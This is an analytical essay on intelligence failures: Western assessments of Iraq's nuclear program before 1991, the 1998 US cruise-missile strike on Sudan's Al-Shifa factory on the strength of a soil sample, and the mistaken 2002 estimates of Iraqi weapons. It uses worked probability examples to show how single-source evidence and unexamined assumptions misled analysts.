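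Analysts did see a good deal of the centrifuge program. *Early Western Assessments*, a summary by the Federation of American Scientists, describes Iraqi attempts from 1988 on to get centrifuge parts and technology in Britain, West Germany, the Netherlands and France. By early 1990 Western governments were certain that Iraq intended to build a secret centrifuge plant, but they did not know how much help it was getting. German experts had sold Iraq secret drawings and reports, and Iraqi trainees at a German company had slipped into closed areas and copied the layout of its centrifuge piping.

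Iraq's centrifuge program may have made its electromagnetic enrichment program harder to detect. Analysts had good evidence of one secret enrichment program, which used the technology they expected and explained the suspicious purchases. They had no obvious reason to look for a second program that left hardly any trace in the export records.

### Defectors and documents

After the cease-fire, an Iraqi engineer fled to the West and described large parts of the program that had escaped both bombing and detection, including a big array of electromagnetic machines. At least two more Iraqis with detailed knowledge had followed by September. The program employed thousands of people throughout the 1980s, but these informants came forward only after the war.

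Under the cease-fire, the UN Security Council gave inspectors far greater rights than ordinary safeguards allow. Iraq removed the electromagnetic equipment from Tuwaitha and Tarmiya, hid it, and refused to let inspectors into a hiding place at Falluja. After that confrontation, Iraq revised its declaration on 7 July 1991, but according to FAS it still denied what Al Atheer was for and where the centrifuge work had taken place.

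In September a defector told the inspectors which building and room in Baghdad held the program's records. Iraqi guards kept the team in a car park for days because it refused to hand back the papers. That inspection produced the first conclusive evidence that Iraq had been designing an implosion bomb to fit on a missile.

The captured papers also showed that some of the inspectors' early estimates were too high. In the summer of 1991, they had estimated that Tarmiya would make 12 to 15 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium a year, and a few thought it might make over 20. These estimates assumed that the separators would work as designed, but Albright found from the monthly progress reports that they did not. Iraq had installed only eight of the 90 planned separators at Tarmiya, and in their best month they ran at about 5 percent of their design output. In all, the electromagnetic program had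 produced about 1.3 kilograms of low-enriched uranium and almost nothing usable in a bomb.

This helps explain why the prewar forecasts were better than the target list. In early 1990 Western analysts thought Iraq was unlikely to succeed in building a weapon before 1995 unless it got a lot of foreign help. Albright, with far more information, later estimated that Iraq would have enriched enough uranium for its first bomb by 1995. The analysts had missed the biggest enrichment plant in the country, but the plant barely worked, so missing it hardly affected their forecast. They were somewhat lucky, because if the separators had met their targets, the same omission would have made the forecast wrong by two years or more.

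Some of the program stayed hidden for years even with inspectors in the country. In 1994, other governments told inspectors about a small laser enrichment project. In August 1995, Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law, who had overseen the weapons programs, defected to Jordan. Iraq then handed over more than 500,000 pages of documents and admitted the real importance of Rashdiya, which defectors had identified in 1991.

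### The reactor fuel

Iraq also admitted in 1995 to a crash program that the 1991 bombing had stopped. In mid-August 1990, soon after the invasion of Kuwait, its leaders ordered scientists to build one bomb within six months using the highly enriched fuel from the country's research reactors. The IAEA had this fuel under safeguards. It contained 39.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in 175 fuel elements, including the roughly 12 kilograms from France that had survived Israel's 1981 strike.

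Engineers installed equipment at Tuwaitha to dissolve the fuel and recover the uranium. The equipment was ready to run just before the air campaign began, and they had cut the ends off one fresh fuel element. The bombing then wrecked the building. Inspectors later judged that Iraq could not realistically have built a device in six months, but that it might have finished one by the end of 1991 if it had solved its remaining design problems.

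Iraq's quickest route to a bomb ran through one of the two nuclear sites on the original list, so the coalition closed it off without knowing that Iraq had started down it. The U.S. Air Force researchers could not have taken this into account in 1993, and their word "inconvenienced" now looks too dismissive for Tuwaitha, though it seems fair for the program as a whole. American analysts had at least considered the danger, and thought in 1990 that a crash effort might give Iraq one crude device in less than a year. Inspectors had counted Iraq's reactor fuel, so outsiders could make forecasts about it much more easily than about the secret plants.

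The fuel survived the bombing because the Iraqis moved some of it. According to the IAEA, they took the irradiated, highly enriched fuel out of Tuwaitha at the height of the attacks and buried it in pits on farmland. In an oral history from PNNL, a US government laboratory, one of the inspectors recalled that the farm lay between Tuwaitha and Baghdad and that the fuel sat there in pools of water. The IAEA wrote that Iraq readily showed inspectors the place, but the inspector remembered "a lot of discussions" before his team found out where the fuel was.

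Inspectors accounted for all of the safeguarded fuel. Most of it was in separate elements that they could count and measure, they had a prewar inventory to check against, and Iraqi technicians helped them with this part of the work. Aircraft flew fresh fuel out of the country in November 1991. A United Nations report at the time listed what remained, including 400 grams of fresh uranium enriched to 93 percent in 23 loose plates, which was probably the element the Iraqis had begun to cut up. The last declared weapons-grade material left in early 1994, according to the IAEA's *Photo Gallery 3, Inspection Findings 1991-1998*. The bulk material was harder to account for. In late 1991 inspectors had yet to verify 46.7 tons of uranium in waste solutions near Mosul and were still asking Iraq to explain discrepancies in its accounts.

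### Did the 1981 raid buy time?

People who think the delay from the Osirak raid was decisive point out that Iraq had no bomb when it faced the coalition ten years later. Tamsett argued that losing the reactor forced Iraq to switch from plutonium to uranium enrichment, where it failed because of supply and engineering problems. *The Begin Doctrine*, from the Israeli security institute INSS, argues more broadly that the raids on Iraq and later Syria delayed both programs for much longer than the technical damage alone would have.

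Reiter replies that Iraq would probably not have had a bomb by 1991 even with Osirak intact. It would have struggled to divert plutonium unnoticed, and its unsolved problems with the weapon itself would have delayed a plutonium bomb too. He also suggests that the raid may have sped up the program. He thinks that without the raid Iraq might have made a little plutonium in the 1980s until someone caught it, but that after the raid it was on course to make larger amounts of enriched uranium in the 1990s with no inspectors watching.

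Using newer Iraqi sources, Braut-Hegghammer (2011) found in *Revisiting Osirak* that Israel's raid led Iraq to start a covert weapons program but also pushed it onto a harder and slower technical route. By 1991 the program, though wasteful, had brought Iraq to the threshold of a weapons capability. In the Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, Braut-Hegghammer added that Iraq had meant to use Osirak to gain know-how for a later reactor outside safeguards, not to make plutonium for bombs. If that is right, the reactor Israel destroyed was valuable to a future weapons program but was not about to supply plutonium for one.

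Much of the evidence that the raid caused the secret program comes from Iraqis. Jafar told inspectors that the enrichment program could not have gone ahead without the raid, and Physics Today reported in 1992 that Iraqis gave the same explanation for their decision to seek weapons. They had a reason to blame Israel, since they were explaining a serious breach of the treaty. But the timing of Jafar's release fits their story, as does the Duelfer Report, the official US account of Iraq's weapons programs written after the 2003 invasion. In a passage quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Osirak Revisited* (2005), the report concludes that losing the reactor and failing to replace it "compelled the Iraqis to pursue a more clandestine uranium enrichment program".

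Calling the raid "decisive" therefore seems too strong. Enrichment was slow partly because of the raid, but Iraq was also fighting Iran until 1988, and from August 1990 a UN embargo kept it from getting the last of its centrifuge-making equipment. The program finally ended because Iraq invaded Kuwait, which led to the bombing and the inspections, and Israel could not have counted on Saddam making that mistake.

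Kreps and Fuhrmann (2011), in *Attacking the Atom*, examined 16 attacks on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007, and separated those in peacetime from those during a war between states. The peacetime attacks modestly delayed the target's program. The wartime attacks had less effect, often because the attacker missed or did not know where the important sites were. Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012), in *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, later gave Iraq in 1991 as an example of an attacker not knowing where important sites were.

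The finding about wartime strikes is easier to trust than the one about peacetime strikes. Only two of the attacks, Israel's raids on Osirak and al-Kibar, took place in peacetime, so the finding of a modest delay depends heavily on what one believes Iraq would have done if Israel had left the reactor alone. Reiter and Tamsett argued about this question, and a larger set of cases does not settle it. Both reactors were also prominent single targets in programs at an early stage. Kreps and Fuhrmann noted that strikes have worked best well before a threat was imminent, which is also when they are hardest to justify under international law.

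### What outsiders could no longer see

The 1981 raid on Osirak made Iraq's nuclear program much harder to watch. Before the raid, Israeli analysts, French technicians and IAEA inspectors could all follow the work at the reactor. Daragahi writes that the raid and the war with Iran ended Iraq's cooperation with European nuclear firms and drove the program underground. Open cooperation on reactors did end, but Iraq kept making purchases for centrifuges through front companies and individual experts, who had strong reasons to keep quiet.

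Many outsiders did not realize how much of Iraq's nuclear program they could no longer see. According to the U.S. Air Force researchers, the West believed that the program was mostly dormant until late in the 1980s. Braut-Hegghammer warns that strikes can create this false sense of security, since destroying a reactor appears to end the threat. Even if the Osirak raid delayed Iraq by several years, nobody outside the country could tell how long the delay was or notice when it had ended.

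The Air Force researchers doubted that any intelligence service could have learned as much as inspectors later did through repeated site visits. They were more critical of the coalition for apparently never seriously considering how Iraq might use concealment and deception to blunt an air campaign. Iraq had an obvious reason to hide its next reactor, since bombers had destroyed one ten years earlier. Having been surprised by what Iraq had hidden, the agencies were less willing to give it the benefit of the doubt before the 2003 war.

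## How did a soil sample lead to the strike on the Al-Shifa factory?

US analysts overlooked weapons work in Iraqi buildings they already knew about before the 1991 war, but in Sudan in 1998 they probably saw weapons work where there was none.

On 7 August 1998 al-Qaeda bombed the US embassies in Kenya and Tanzania, killing 224 people. On 20 August the United States fired cruise missiles at al-Qaeda's camps in Afghanistan and at the Al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Khartoum, Sudan. Thirteen missiles hit the factory, according to the Harvard Sussex Program's *The CBW Conventions Bulletin* (1998), a journal on chemical and biological weapons.

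The case against the factory rested on a series of inferences. A CIA operative had secretly collected soil at or near it. A laboratory found that the soil contained EMPTA, a chemical that appears near the end of one method of making the nerve agent VX. Officials knew of no ordinary use for EMPTA, so they concluded that the factory was making it. They also believed the factory belonged to the Sudanese military's industrial corporation, to which al-Qaeda's leader, Osama bin Laden, had given money. If these inferences were right, bin Laden might soon have nerve gas.

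On the day of the strike, a Pentagon briefer told reporters that the United States knew "with high confidence" that the factory produced a chemical unique to VX. This claim went beyond the evidence. Daniel Benjamin and Steven Simon, both on the National Security Council staff at the time of the strike, defended it in The New York Review of Books in December 2001, but conceded that the intelligence showed only that EMPTA was present, not that anyone was making weapons there.

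### The soil

Published accounts disagree about where the operative collected the soil. Officials told reporters in August 1998 that it came from the factory's grounds. Paul Pillar, a former deputy chief of the CIA's Counterterrorist Center, wrote that it came from outside the plant. *Responses to Al Qaeda's Initial Assaults*, a chapter of the 9/11 Commission's report, places it only in the "vicinity" of the plant. The location matters because soil from outside the fence could have picked up a chemical from a neighboring site or a passing truck.

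The date of collection is just as unclear. Some officials said the sample was taken in the weeks before the strike, and others said in the last few months before it. According to Rouhi, the operative took the sample two months before the attack and the laboratory analyzed it a month later.

That month is a problem because EMPTA doesn't last long in soil. A European laboratory added some to Sudanese soil and found that much of it had broken down after one day. After five days, the laboratory could recover less than 2 percent. If the decay continued at that rate, less than one ten-billionth would be left after a month. Cold or dry storage might have preserved it. According to the Harvard Sussex Program, scientists found EMPTA in a blood sample from Japan more than a year after a murder with VX. But the CIA has not explained how it stored the Sudanese soil. Even with perfect storage, the operative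 would probably have had to collect the soil within days of a spill, unless the chemical was leaking regularly.

The laboratory may also have identified the wrong chemical. A former US Army chemical weapons specialist thought it quite possible to confuse EMPTA with a related compound, according to press reports relayed in a military newsgroup post that the chemist George Bizzigotti (1998) answered. Others suggested that the chemical was left over from making pesticides. US officials rejected any innocent explanation. Thomas Pickering, a senior State Department official, told reporters that EMPTA had no commercial applications, did not occur in nature and was not a by-product of another process. Pillar, somewhat more cautiously, allowed that the chemical could conceivably exist for other reasons, but thought none was plausible at that place in Sudan.

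Pickering's last point was not quite right, because VX itself breaks down into EMPTA. The EMPTA might therefore have come from VX that someone stored at the factory or moved through it. That would hardly clear the factory, but the possibility weakens the claim that the factory made EMPTA. Pillar acknowledged that the intelligence did not show whether Al-Shifa's role, if it had one, was production, storage or occasional shipment.

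### What a second sample would have added

The public case rests on a soil sample that one operative collected and one laboratory analyzed. An example with invented numbers shows how much a single such result can prove.

Suppose that 400 of 8,000 suspect factories, or 5 percent, handle a chemical used to make nerve agents. A soil test detects the chemical at 95 percent of those 400 factories and wrongly reports it at 5 percent of the other 7,600. It will flag 380 factories that handle the chemical and 380 that do not. A factory that tests positive therefore has only a 50 percent chance of handling the chemical, even though the test gives the right result for 95 percent of all the factories.

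Suppose a different person collects fresh soil from the 760 flagged factories and a different laboratory tests it. If the second test's errors are unrelated to the first's, it will flag 361 of the guilty factories and only 19 of the innocent ones. A factory flagged by both tests has a 95 percent chance of being guilty.

A repeat test adds much less if it can go wrong for the same reason as the first. Suppose 304 of the 380 false alarms happened because the laboratory mistook a pesticide for EMPTA. If the same laboratory tests those sites again, it will make the same mistake at all 304 and clear nearly all of the other 76. Then 361 guilty factories and about 305 innocent ones will have tested positive twice, so the chance of guilt rises only from 50 to 54 percent. Retesting the same bag of soil wouldn't help either if someone had contaminated the bag.

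Two days before the embassy bombings, the staff of Richard Clarke, the White House's counterterrorism coordinator, wrote that bin Laden "almost certainly has access to VX produced at a plant in Sudan". Senior State Department officials believed they had independently received a similar assessment. The 9/11 Commission found that both groups were probably relying on the same report.

The 5 percent starting figure may be too low, because the CIA had other reasons to suspect Al-Shifa. With a starting probability of 30 percent, a single positive test would raise it to 89 percent. Pillar also wrote that samples from other suspicious sites in Sudan did not contain EMPTA, which is some evidence that the laboratory was not finding it everywhere. But testing more sites also raises the chance of a false positive. At an error rate of 5 percent, testing ten innocent sites gives a 40 percent chance of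 at least one false positive.

### Bin Laden, Iraq and the owner

Even an accurate soil test could not have shown who would get the nerve gas. US officials linked the plant to bin Laden through the Sudanese military's industrial corporation. They said they knew he had given the corporation money, but only that they "believe" Al-Shifa was part of it. Within days, officials admitted to the Associated Press that the plant had no direct financial relationship with bin Laden, according to *Big holes in Washington's excuse for terrorism*, an article in the Australian left-wing newspaper Green Left.

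In six points about the factory and bin Laden, the Pentagon briefer did not mention the factory's listed owner, a businessman named Salah Idris. The US Treasury froze his assets after the strike. Idris sued, and some months later the Treasury released the money. Officials said they could not reveal their evidence in court without losing the ability to collect more. That is a reasonable motive for secrecy, but it means outsiders cannot check the evidence.

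Idris's lawyers hired Kroll Associates, a firm of private investigators. The Independent's *Factory bombed by US was not terror plant* reported that Kroll found no evidence connecting Idris or the factory to terrorism. According to another Independent article, Kroll did find that a previous part-owner had done one business deal with bin Laden. Kroll also concluded that the factory had no military guards and lacked the equipment to make any chemicals. Kroll was working for one side in a lawsuit, but its claims about the guards and equipment concern a building that journalists and foreign visitors had seen.

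US officials also said they had intercepted telephone calls between the factory's directors and Emad al-Ani, an official at an Iraqi drug company that US intelligence thought was responsible for Iraq's chemical weapons. Benjamin and Simon add that only Iraq made VX by a method involving EMPTA. The Iraqi link is probably the best support for the soil result, because it came from a different kind of source. But the public accounts do not include the subject of the calls, and two drug manufacturers might have been discussing drugs. Iraq denied that al-Ani was cooperating with Sudan. Even if Iraq was helping the Sudanese government make nerve gas, that would be little evidence that bin Laden would receive any.

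More evidence appeared in 2001, at the trial of the embassy bombers. Jamal al-Fadl, a Sudanese defector from al-Qaeda, testified that in 1993 or early 1994 he had visited a building in Khartoum where, other members told him, al-Qaeda was helping the government make chemical weapons. His secondhand account supports the general suspicion about Sudan, but the building was in Hilat Koko, a few miles from Al-Shifa. Benjamin and Simon recognized that the United States might therefore have hit the wrong target. They thought it most plausible that both sites were involved, but that explanation depends heavily on trusting the soil sample.

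### What officials knew about the medicines

The CIA knew that Al-Shifa made medicines. According to Benjamin and Simon, that information never reached cabinet officials or Sandy Berger, Clinton's national security adviser. These officials had been calling the factory simply a chemical plant, and reporters' questions about its medicines surprised them.

The factory could have made chemical weapons even though it made medicines. Iraq had made chemical weapons in dual-use plants, and US officials told CBS News that the medicines might be a cover (*Sudan Plant*). The officials choosing targets still needed to know about the medicines, which affected both how likely a mistake was and how much harm it would do. Clinton did weigh civilian harm when he knew about it. He removed a second Sudanese target, a tannery that officials believed bin Laden owned, because he saw little point in killing uninvolved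 people without doing bin Laden much damage.

### Doubts before the strike

On 11 August, nine days before the missiles hit, Mary McCarthy, the White House official in charge of intelligence programs, wrote to Berger that "we will need much better intelligence on this facility" before seriously considering any options. She called the link to bin Laden "rather uncertain at this point".

Janet Reno, the attorney general, had more qualms than Clinton's other principal advisers. She worried about attacking two Muslim countries at once, and later said she had felt the "premise kept shifting". She shared her concerns with the CIA director, the White House counsel and Berger, but not with Clinton. The advisers unanimously recommended the strike.

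The public heard none of this uncertainty. Berger said on television the next day that the physical evidence "was indisputable as far as we're concerned".

Berger later told the 9/11 Commission that he had imagined deciding against the strike and then seeing nerve gas used in the New York subway two weeks later. The fear was plausible, since a Japanese cult had released sarin, another nerve agent, in the Tokyo subway in 1995, and bin Laden had reportedly spoken of wanting at least 10,000 casualties. Even a small chance of a terrible enough attack can justify acting. But the argument also requires that bombing the factory would have stopped the attack. If Clarke's staff were right that bin Laden almost certainly had access to VX already, some of it might have been elsewhere by the time of the strike.

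Michael Barletta, an analyst at the Center for Nonproliferation Studies, wrote the most detailed critique of the decision. VOA's *Did the US Bomb the Wrong Sudanese Plant in 1998?* (2001) reports his conclusion that the factory was making only pharmaceuticals. He thought Clinton's advisers had moved too fast and, in trying to prevent leaks, had failed to consider all the intelligence the government had. Barletta had the advantage of hindsight and more time for research, but the medicines are a clear example of his point, because the CIA already knew about them and only had to pass the information on.

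### Testing the ruins

Sudan asked the UN Security Council to send a fact-finding mission to the factory. The United States opposed this, and its deputy representative at the UN, Peter Burleigh, said he saw no point in a technical team "to confirm something that we already know". Amy Smithson, a chemical weapons specialist who found the US case convincing, told CBS that "soil samples don't lie" but that international inspectors should still settle the matter. An inspection in those first weeks could have provided the independent second test that the US government did not have before the strike. Because the United States refused one, the factory's owner paid for the testing.

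In September, Idris commissioned a study of samples from the ruins. Thomas Tullius, the chair of chemistry at Boston University, presented the results. Risen and Johnston (1999) reported in *Experts Find No Arms Chemicals at Bombed Sudan Plant* that the chemists had found no traces of chemical weapon compounds in soil, sludge or debris. The laboratories tested for EMPTA and EMPA, the substance EMPTA first breaks down into, and found neither.

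The missing EMPA is more informative than the missing EMPTA, because chemists expect EMPA to last for years, while EMPTA would have disappeared long before. Rouhi compares EMPA with a very similar breakdown product of sarin, which British scientists found in soil from a Kurdish village in Iraq four years after a chemical attack.

Eric Reeves, an American critic of the Sudanese government, complained in a 2002 letter to The New York Review of Books that Benjamin and Simon had ignored these findings. Benjamin replied that Idris was suing the United States and had paid for the study, that Tullius had never visited the site, and that nobody had published the results. He added that firefighters' hoses and seasonal rain had repeatedly washed the ground before anyone took the samples.

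Benjamin's objection about water is fair, but the Kurdish soil had presumably been through four years of weather. A small operation might also have left residue only in a few places that the samplers missed, or outside the factory, if that is where the CIA's soil came from. How much the negative result should count depends on how likely the chemists were to find residue if it had ever been there. Suppose the chance of guilt was 50 percent before the tests, and an innocent site never tests positive. Finding no residue would lower that chance to 33 percent if the chemists would have found it at half of all guilty sites, and to 9 percent if they would have found it at nine out of ten.

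### The officials' defense

The officials who made the decision have mostly stood by it. Clinton, Vice President Al Gore, Berger, Clarke and George Tenet, director of the CIA, told the 9/11 Commission that their judgment had been right, and pointed to the soil sample. McCarthy changed her mind, and in April 2000 she and Clarke told Berger that, on balance, they thought the CIA's claim was valid. Madeleine Albright, secretary of state in 1998, told the commission that she still believed the plant "was connected to this network that Osama bin Laden had had in Sudan", as OODA Loop (2004) reported. This was a much weaker claim than the original one, that the plant was producing a chemical for VX.

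The 9/11 Commission had access to classified documents and interviewed most of these people. It found no reason to doubt that they had acted on national security grounds, despite suspicions that Clinton wanted to distract the public from the Lewinsky scandal. But it reported that no independent evidence had emerged to corroborate the CIA's assessment.

Benjamin and Simon argue that critics demanded courtroom standards from intelligence work, which always involves inference. An operative with a bag of soil cannot prove that nobody tampered with it. They are right that a government can't wait for proof when it fears a nerve gas attack. But the strike needed stronger evidence than it had, because each of the main links in the case depended on a single source or an ambiguous connection, and McCarthy had identified the weakness in time. Someone may once have had EMPTA at or near Al-Shifa, but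 the evidence gives little reason to believe that the factory was making nerve gas for bin Laden.

### The harm

The missiles killed a guard and injured other people. Human Rights Watch (1998) asked Clinton to compensate the injured and the guard's relatives, and said he could do so without admitting fault. Idris sued for the cost of rebuilding. In 2001 the US government was still contesting the suit and had not admitted any error.

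The strike also damaged the US government's credibility. The 9/11 Commission thought that the weak evidence about Al-Shifa, the failure to kill bin Laden and the partisan mood probably affected later decisions about using force against him, although Berger said he had not felt constrained. Reeves argued that the attack had endangered relief supplies to southern Sudan, which needed the Sudanese government's permission. Benjamin replied that Sudan never interrupted the supplies.

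The factory had also supplied much of Sudan's medicine. Barletta, working from press reports, put its share at 50 to 60 percent of the country's pharmaceutical needs. The Sudanese government's figure was nearly half, according to Democracy Now!'s *U.S. Changes Explanation of Sudan Bombing*. Barletta described the factory as the largest of six pharmaceutical plants in Khartoum, with more than 300 workers. It made drugs for malaria, tuberculosis, diabetes, high blood pressure and other diseases, as well as 12 veterinary products, including a parasite treatment that helped keep Sudan's livestock alive.

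Benjamin and Simon accept that the factory appears to have made large amounts of medicine, but call most accounts of its production incomplete or anecdotal. The production figures also don't measure how many people went without treatment or died when the factory stopped. That would depend on how quickly Sudan could import replacements and who could afford them. The United States did not offer to make up the shortfall. Benjamin and Simon wrote that it should have, though they still thought the strike was justified.

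## Why did intelligence agencies report weapons in Iraq that did not exist?

In October 2002, US intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear program. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003. The Iraq Survey Group, a US-led team of investigators, then searched the country and found almost nothing that the agencies had described.

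The agencies' judgments supported an invasion rather than a strike on a single building. After an invasion, investigators can check suspect sites far more thoroughly than after bombing, because they can enter the buildings, read the files and question the staff. Iraq is therefore an unusually well-documented false positive. The Senate Intelligence Committee and Britain's Butler review examined it in 2004. In 2005, the WMD Commission, chaired by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb, concluded that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their judgments, as the Arms Control Association reported.

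The agencies wrote their National Intelligence Estimate in about three weeks, after a senator asked for one. The table compares the estimate's main judgments, from the *Key Judgments [from October 2002 NIE]* (2002), with what investigators found.

| Subject | October 2002 estimate | Iraq Survey Group |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Most agencies: Iraq was restarting its program and was likely to have a bomb by 2007 to 2009 (moderate confidence) | The program ended in 1991, and Iraq's ability to restart it decayed |
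| Biological | Iraq had weapons and mobile plants (high confidence in the weapons) | Iraq destroyed its weapons in 1991 and had no mobile plants |
| Chemical | Iraq had weapons (high confidence), probably 100 to 500 tons, and had resumed production | Iraq destroyed its hidden stockpile in 1991, with no credible sign of later production |
| Missiles | Some exceeded the UN range limit of 150 km, and Iraq had hidden up to a few dozen Scud-type missiles | The first claim was right and the second wrong |
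| Drones | Iraq was developing one, probably to spread biological agents | The drones were for reconnaissance and electronic warfare |

### Curveball and the mobile laboratories

The informant behind the biological judgment was an Iraqi chemical engineer code-named Curveball. He claimed that Iraq was making biological agents in mobile plants, which would explain why inspectors had never found any. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a 'Curveball'*, his handlers in Germany's intelligence service questioned him themselves and refused to let the CIA do so. The US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) passed along almost 100 of his reports between January 2000 and September 2001.

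Nobody on the American side properly checked Curveball. DIA officers saw themselves as a conduit and left it to analysts to decide whether to believe him. The analysts could judge only whether his story was plausible, and it was, because he gave detailed technical descriptions and contractors who tried out his design found that it worked. Their test showed that someone could build such a plant, but not that Iraq had built one. In the estimate, the agencies called him "credible", meaning roughly that his account was technically plausible, but a reader could easily have taken the word to mean that he was reliable.

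There were warnings about Curveball. An American official who met him in May 2000 noticed that he was badly hungover and spoke excellent English, though his handlers had said he spoke none. In April 2002 another foreign service wrote that it was inclined to believe much of his reporting, but that some of his behavior was typical of fabricators. Satellite images of the site he had described showed a wall across the path he said the trailers took. Analysts speculated that the wall was a temporary structure meant to fool them.

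The agencies said they had several sources for the mobile plants. There were three others, but each had supplied only one report. One retracted his account in October 2003. Another, introduced by an Iraqi exile group, was already a known fabricator. The DIA had issued a warning about him in May 2002 but had not withdrawn his report, and analysts began using it again two months later. American officials never learned who had supplied the third source's information.

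In the fall of 2002, a representative of the German service told a CIA division chief over lunch that Curveball might be making things up. CIA officers argued about him at a meeting on 19 December, and the analyst who defended him prevailed. The division chief says he later warned the CIA's deputy director, John McLaughlin, and then the director, George Tenet. McLaughlin does not remember being warned, and Tenet denies that he was. Secretary of State Colin Powell had not heard about these doubts when he described the mobile laboratories to the UN Security Council on 5 February 2003. According to the National Security Archive, both the WMD Commission and the Senate committee found that this part of his speech rested mainly on Curveball.

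After the invasion, investigators learned that Curveball had lost his job in 1995, the year he said his office began the secret project. He had also claimed that he was present when an accident killed 12 workers in 1998, but he was abroad then. The CIA finally questioned him in March 2004, and he could not explain the wall. The CIA had also announced that two trailers were probably biological weapons plants, but they were almost certainly for making hydrogen.

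### The aluminum tubes

In 2001 the United States learned that Iraq was trying to buy a very large number of high-strength aluminum tubes, and it obtained samples from a shipment seized overseas. CIA analysts thought the tubes were for rotors, the spinning cylinders inside centrifuges. The Department of Energy, which had the government's main nuclear expertise, thought they were more likely for the bodies of 81-millimeter artillery rockets.

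Analysts could have settled much of this disagreement by comparing the tubes with those of a known Iraqi rocket. In 1996 Iraq had declared to the IAEA that it used the same alloy in a rocket called the Nasser 81, whose tubes had the same dimensions, including wall thickness. Energy Department analysts had published those dimensions in August 2001. But the Army's National Ground Intelligence Center, the official experts on conventional weapons, judged the tubes a poor choice for rockets. Its two main rocket analysts later said they had not known the Nasser 81's dimensions. The Senate committee called the center's work a "serious lapse".

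The CIA treated the Army center's opinion as expert support. When a CIA officer suggested getting the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied, the agency refused because it had already judged that the tubes were for centrifuges.

The tubes could have worked in centrifuges, but not well. Tests at Oak Ridge National Laboratory implied that Iraq would need 10,000 to 14,000 centrifuges made with them to produce enough uranium for one bomb a year. A centrifuge Iraq built before 1991 could do four to five times as much work. Iraq was also seeking enough tubes for at least 100,000 centrifuges, and the Energy Department pointed out that no country pursuing a bomb had ever run that many. That many tubes would make more sense for rockets, which an army uses up.

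CIA officials told policymakers that the agencies disagreed about what the tubes were for but all agreed that they *could* be used in centrifuges. This was true but not very informative, since the tubes could also be used in rockets, which they fitted exactly.

The agencies' agreement that Iraq was restarting its nuclear program was also weaker than it looked. The CIA and DIA would not have reached that conclusion without the tubes. The Energy Department rejected the tubes as evidence but accepted the conclusion for other reasons, including reports that Iraq had sought uranium from Niger. The other agencies gave those reports little weight. An Energy Department analyst denied any political pressure but later admitted that the department "didn't want to come out before the war" and say that Iraq was not rebuilding its nuclear program. The documents behind the Niger reports turned out to be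 crude forgeries, including one that mentioned a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", although that date was a Friday.

The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented. It thought Saddam still wanted nuclear weapons but saw no compelling case that he had a comprehensive program to get them. It considered rockets a far more likely use for the tubes, partly because Iraq was making so little effort to hide the purchases.

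The Iraq Survey Group also concluded that rockets were the best explanation for the tubes, though an imperfect one, because Iraq had demanded very precise tubes from abroad while accepting cruder ones made at home. Investigators attributed this largely to bureaucracy and fear. Some engineers had tightened the specifications to make the rockets more accurate, and others had done so to appear effective to a demanding boss.

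### Tanker trucks at ammunition depots

Through 2001 the agencies said they had no evidence that Iraq was making chemical weapons on a large scale. They changed their minds in 2002, mainly because of satellite images of about 11 sites. They reasoned roughly as follows:

1. Tanker trucks of a type that had accompanied chemical weapons in the 1980s were visiting the depots, so the depots were handling chemical weapons.
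2. The trucks came often, so Iraq must already have distributed chemical weapons to its forces.
3. To have that many weapons in circulation, Iraq must have added to its stockpile in the past year.
4. It must therefore have restarted production.

The later steps all depend on the first, and the WMD Commission suggested that the trucks might have been there to supply water or put out fires. After the war, imagery analysts re-examined the Al Musayyib depot, one of the two strongest cases. With the help of former commanders' accounts, they concluded that they had seen ordinary maintenance and logistics. The Iraq Survey Group searched both sites in depth and found no chemical weapons at either.

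Airstrikes on those sites in 2002 would have hit real military depots. Ammunition might well have exploded, which would have looked like confirmation of the intelligence.

Analysts also believed that truck traffic had increased from March 2002, the same month the United States began photographing suspect sites more often. Coverage of sites linked to Iraqi weapons programs more than doubled from 2001 to 2002 and expanded to depots, such as Al Musayyib, that satellites had not regularly photographed before.

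Increased satellite coverage could mislead an analyst. Suppose a tanker visits a depot one day in ten. If a satellite photographs the depot on 20 days a year, analysts will see the truck about twice. If it photographs the depot on 60 days, they will see it about six times, even though the truck comes no more often. Comparing the number of sightings with the number of photographs would expose the mistake, but at a newly covered depot, analysts have no earlier photographs to use as a baseline. Many analysts working on Iraq did not know how much the coverage had changed, because the people in charge of the satellites had not made it clear to them.

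### How assumptions became evidence

The stockpile figure had a similar history. In 1999 analysts estimated that Iraq had 10 to 100 tons of chemical agent, based on gaps in its accounts of its old weapons. In 2002 they raised the range to 100 to 500 tons. The agencies admitted in the 2002 estimate that they had little specific information about the stockpile, but they did not make clear how much the figure depended on those gaps.

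Those gaps, which analysts later treated as a sign of hidden weapons, resulted partly from the coalition's 1991 bombing of Iraq's main chemical weapons site. *Al Muthanna Chemical Weapons Complex*, an annex to the Duelfer Report (2004), reports that the bombing ended production there but left large stocks intact, and that some bunkers collapsed on weapons and equipment nobody had counted. UN teams later oversaw the destruction of 30,000 munitions and 480,000 liters of chemical agent, but some munitions were too dangerous to destroy and stayed in sealed bunkers. Iraq then dug up and demolished much of the site, sometimes without monitors present. After that, even an honest Iraqi official could not have produced a complete account.

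Weak evidence about one weapons program also strengthened beliefs about another. A senior chemical weapons analyst told the WMD Commission that he and his colleagues had begun to think Iraq did not have much of a chemical program. Curveball's lies about biological weapons reversed that trend, because the analysts reasonably inferred that a government hiding biological weapons was probably hiding chemical ones too.

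Analysts also excused errors by sources who supported what they already believed. One informant reported a castor oil factory that could make sarin. Castor beans yield a different poison, ricin, so analysts took him to mean that the factory could make both. Another informant claimed that Iraq had built a combined nuclear, biological and chemical weapon. Analysts recognized that this was absurd but kept using other parts of his reporting.

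When evidence was missing, analysts often concluded that Iraq was hiding it. They called Iraq's statement that the tubes were for rockets a "cover story". The CIA wrote in a memo for a senior policymaker that years of fruitless UN searches for the mobile laboratories "indicate they are well hidden". In the estimate, the agencies stated with high confidence that they were not detecting portions of Iraq's programs. They had missed most of Iraq's nuclear program before 1991 and were determined not to be fooled again. But if a failed search counts as evidence of good hiding, almost nothing can count against the theory. A failed search should have lowered the odds that there was anything to find, as the clean samples from Al-Shifa should have.

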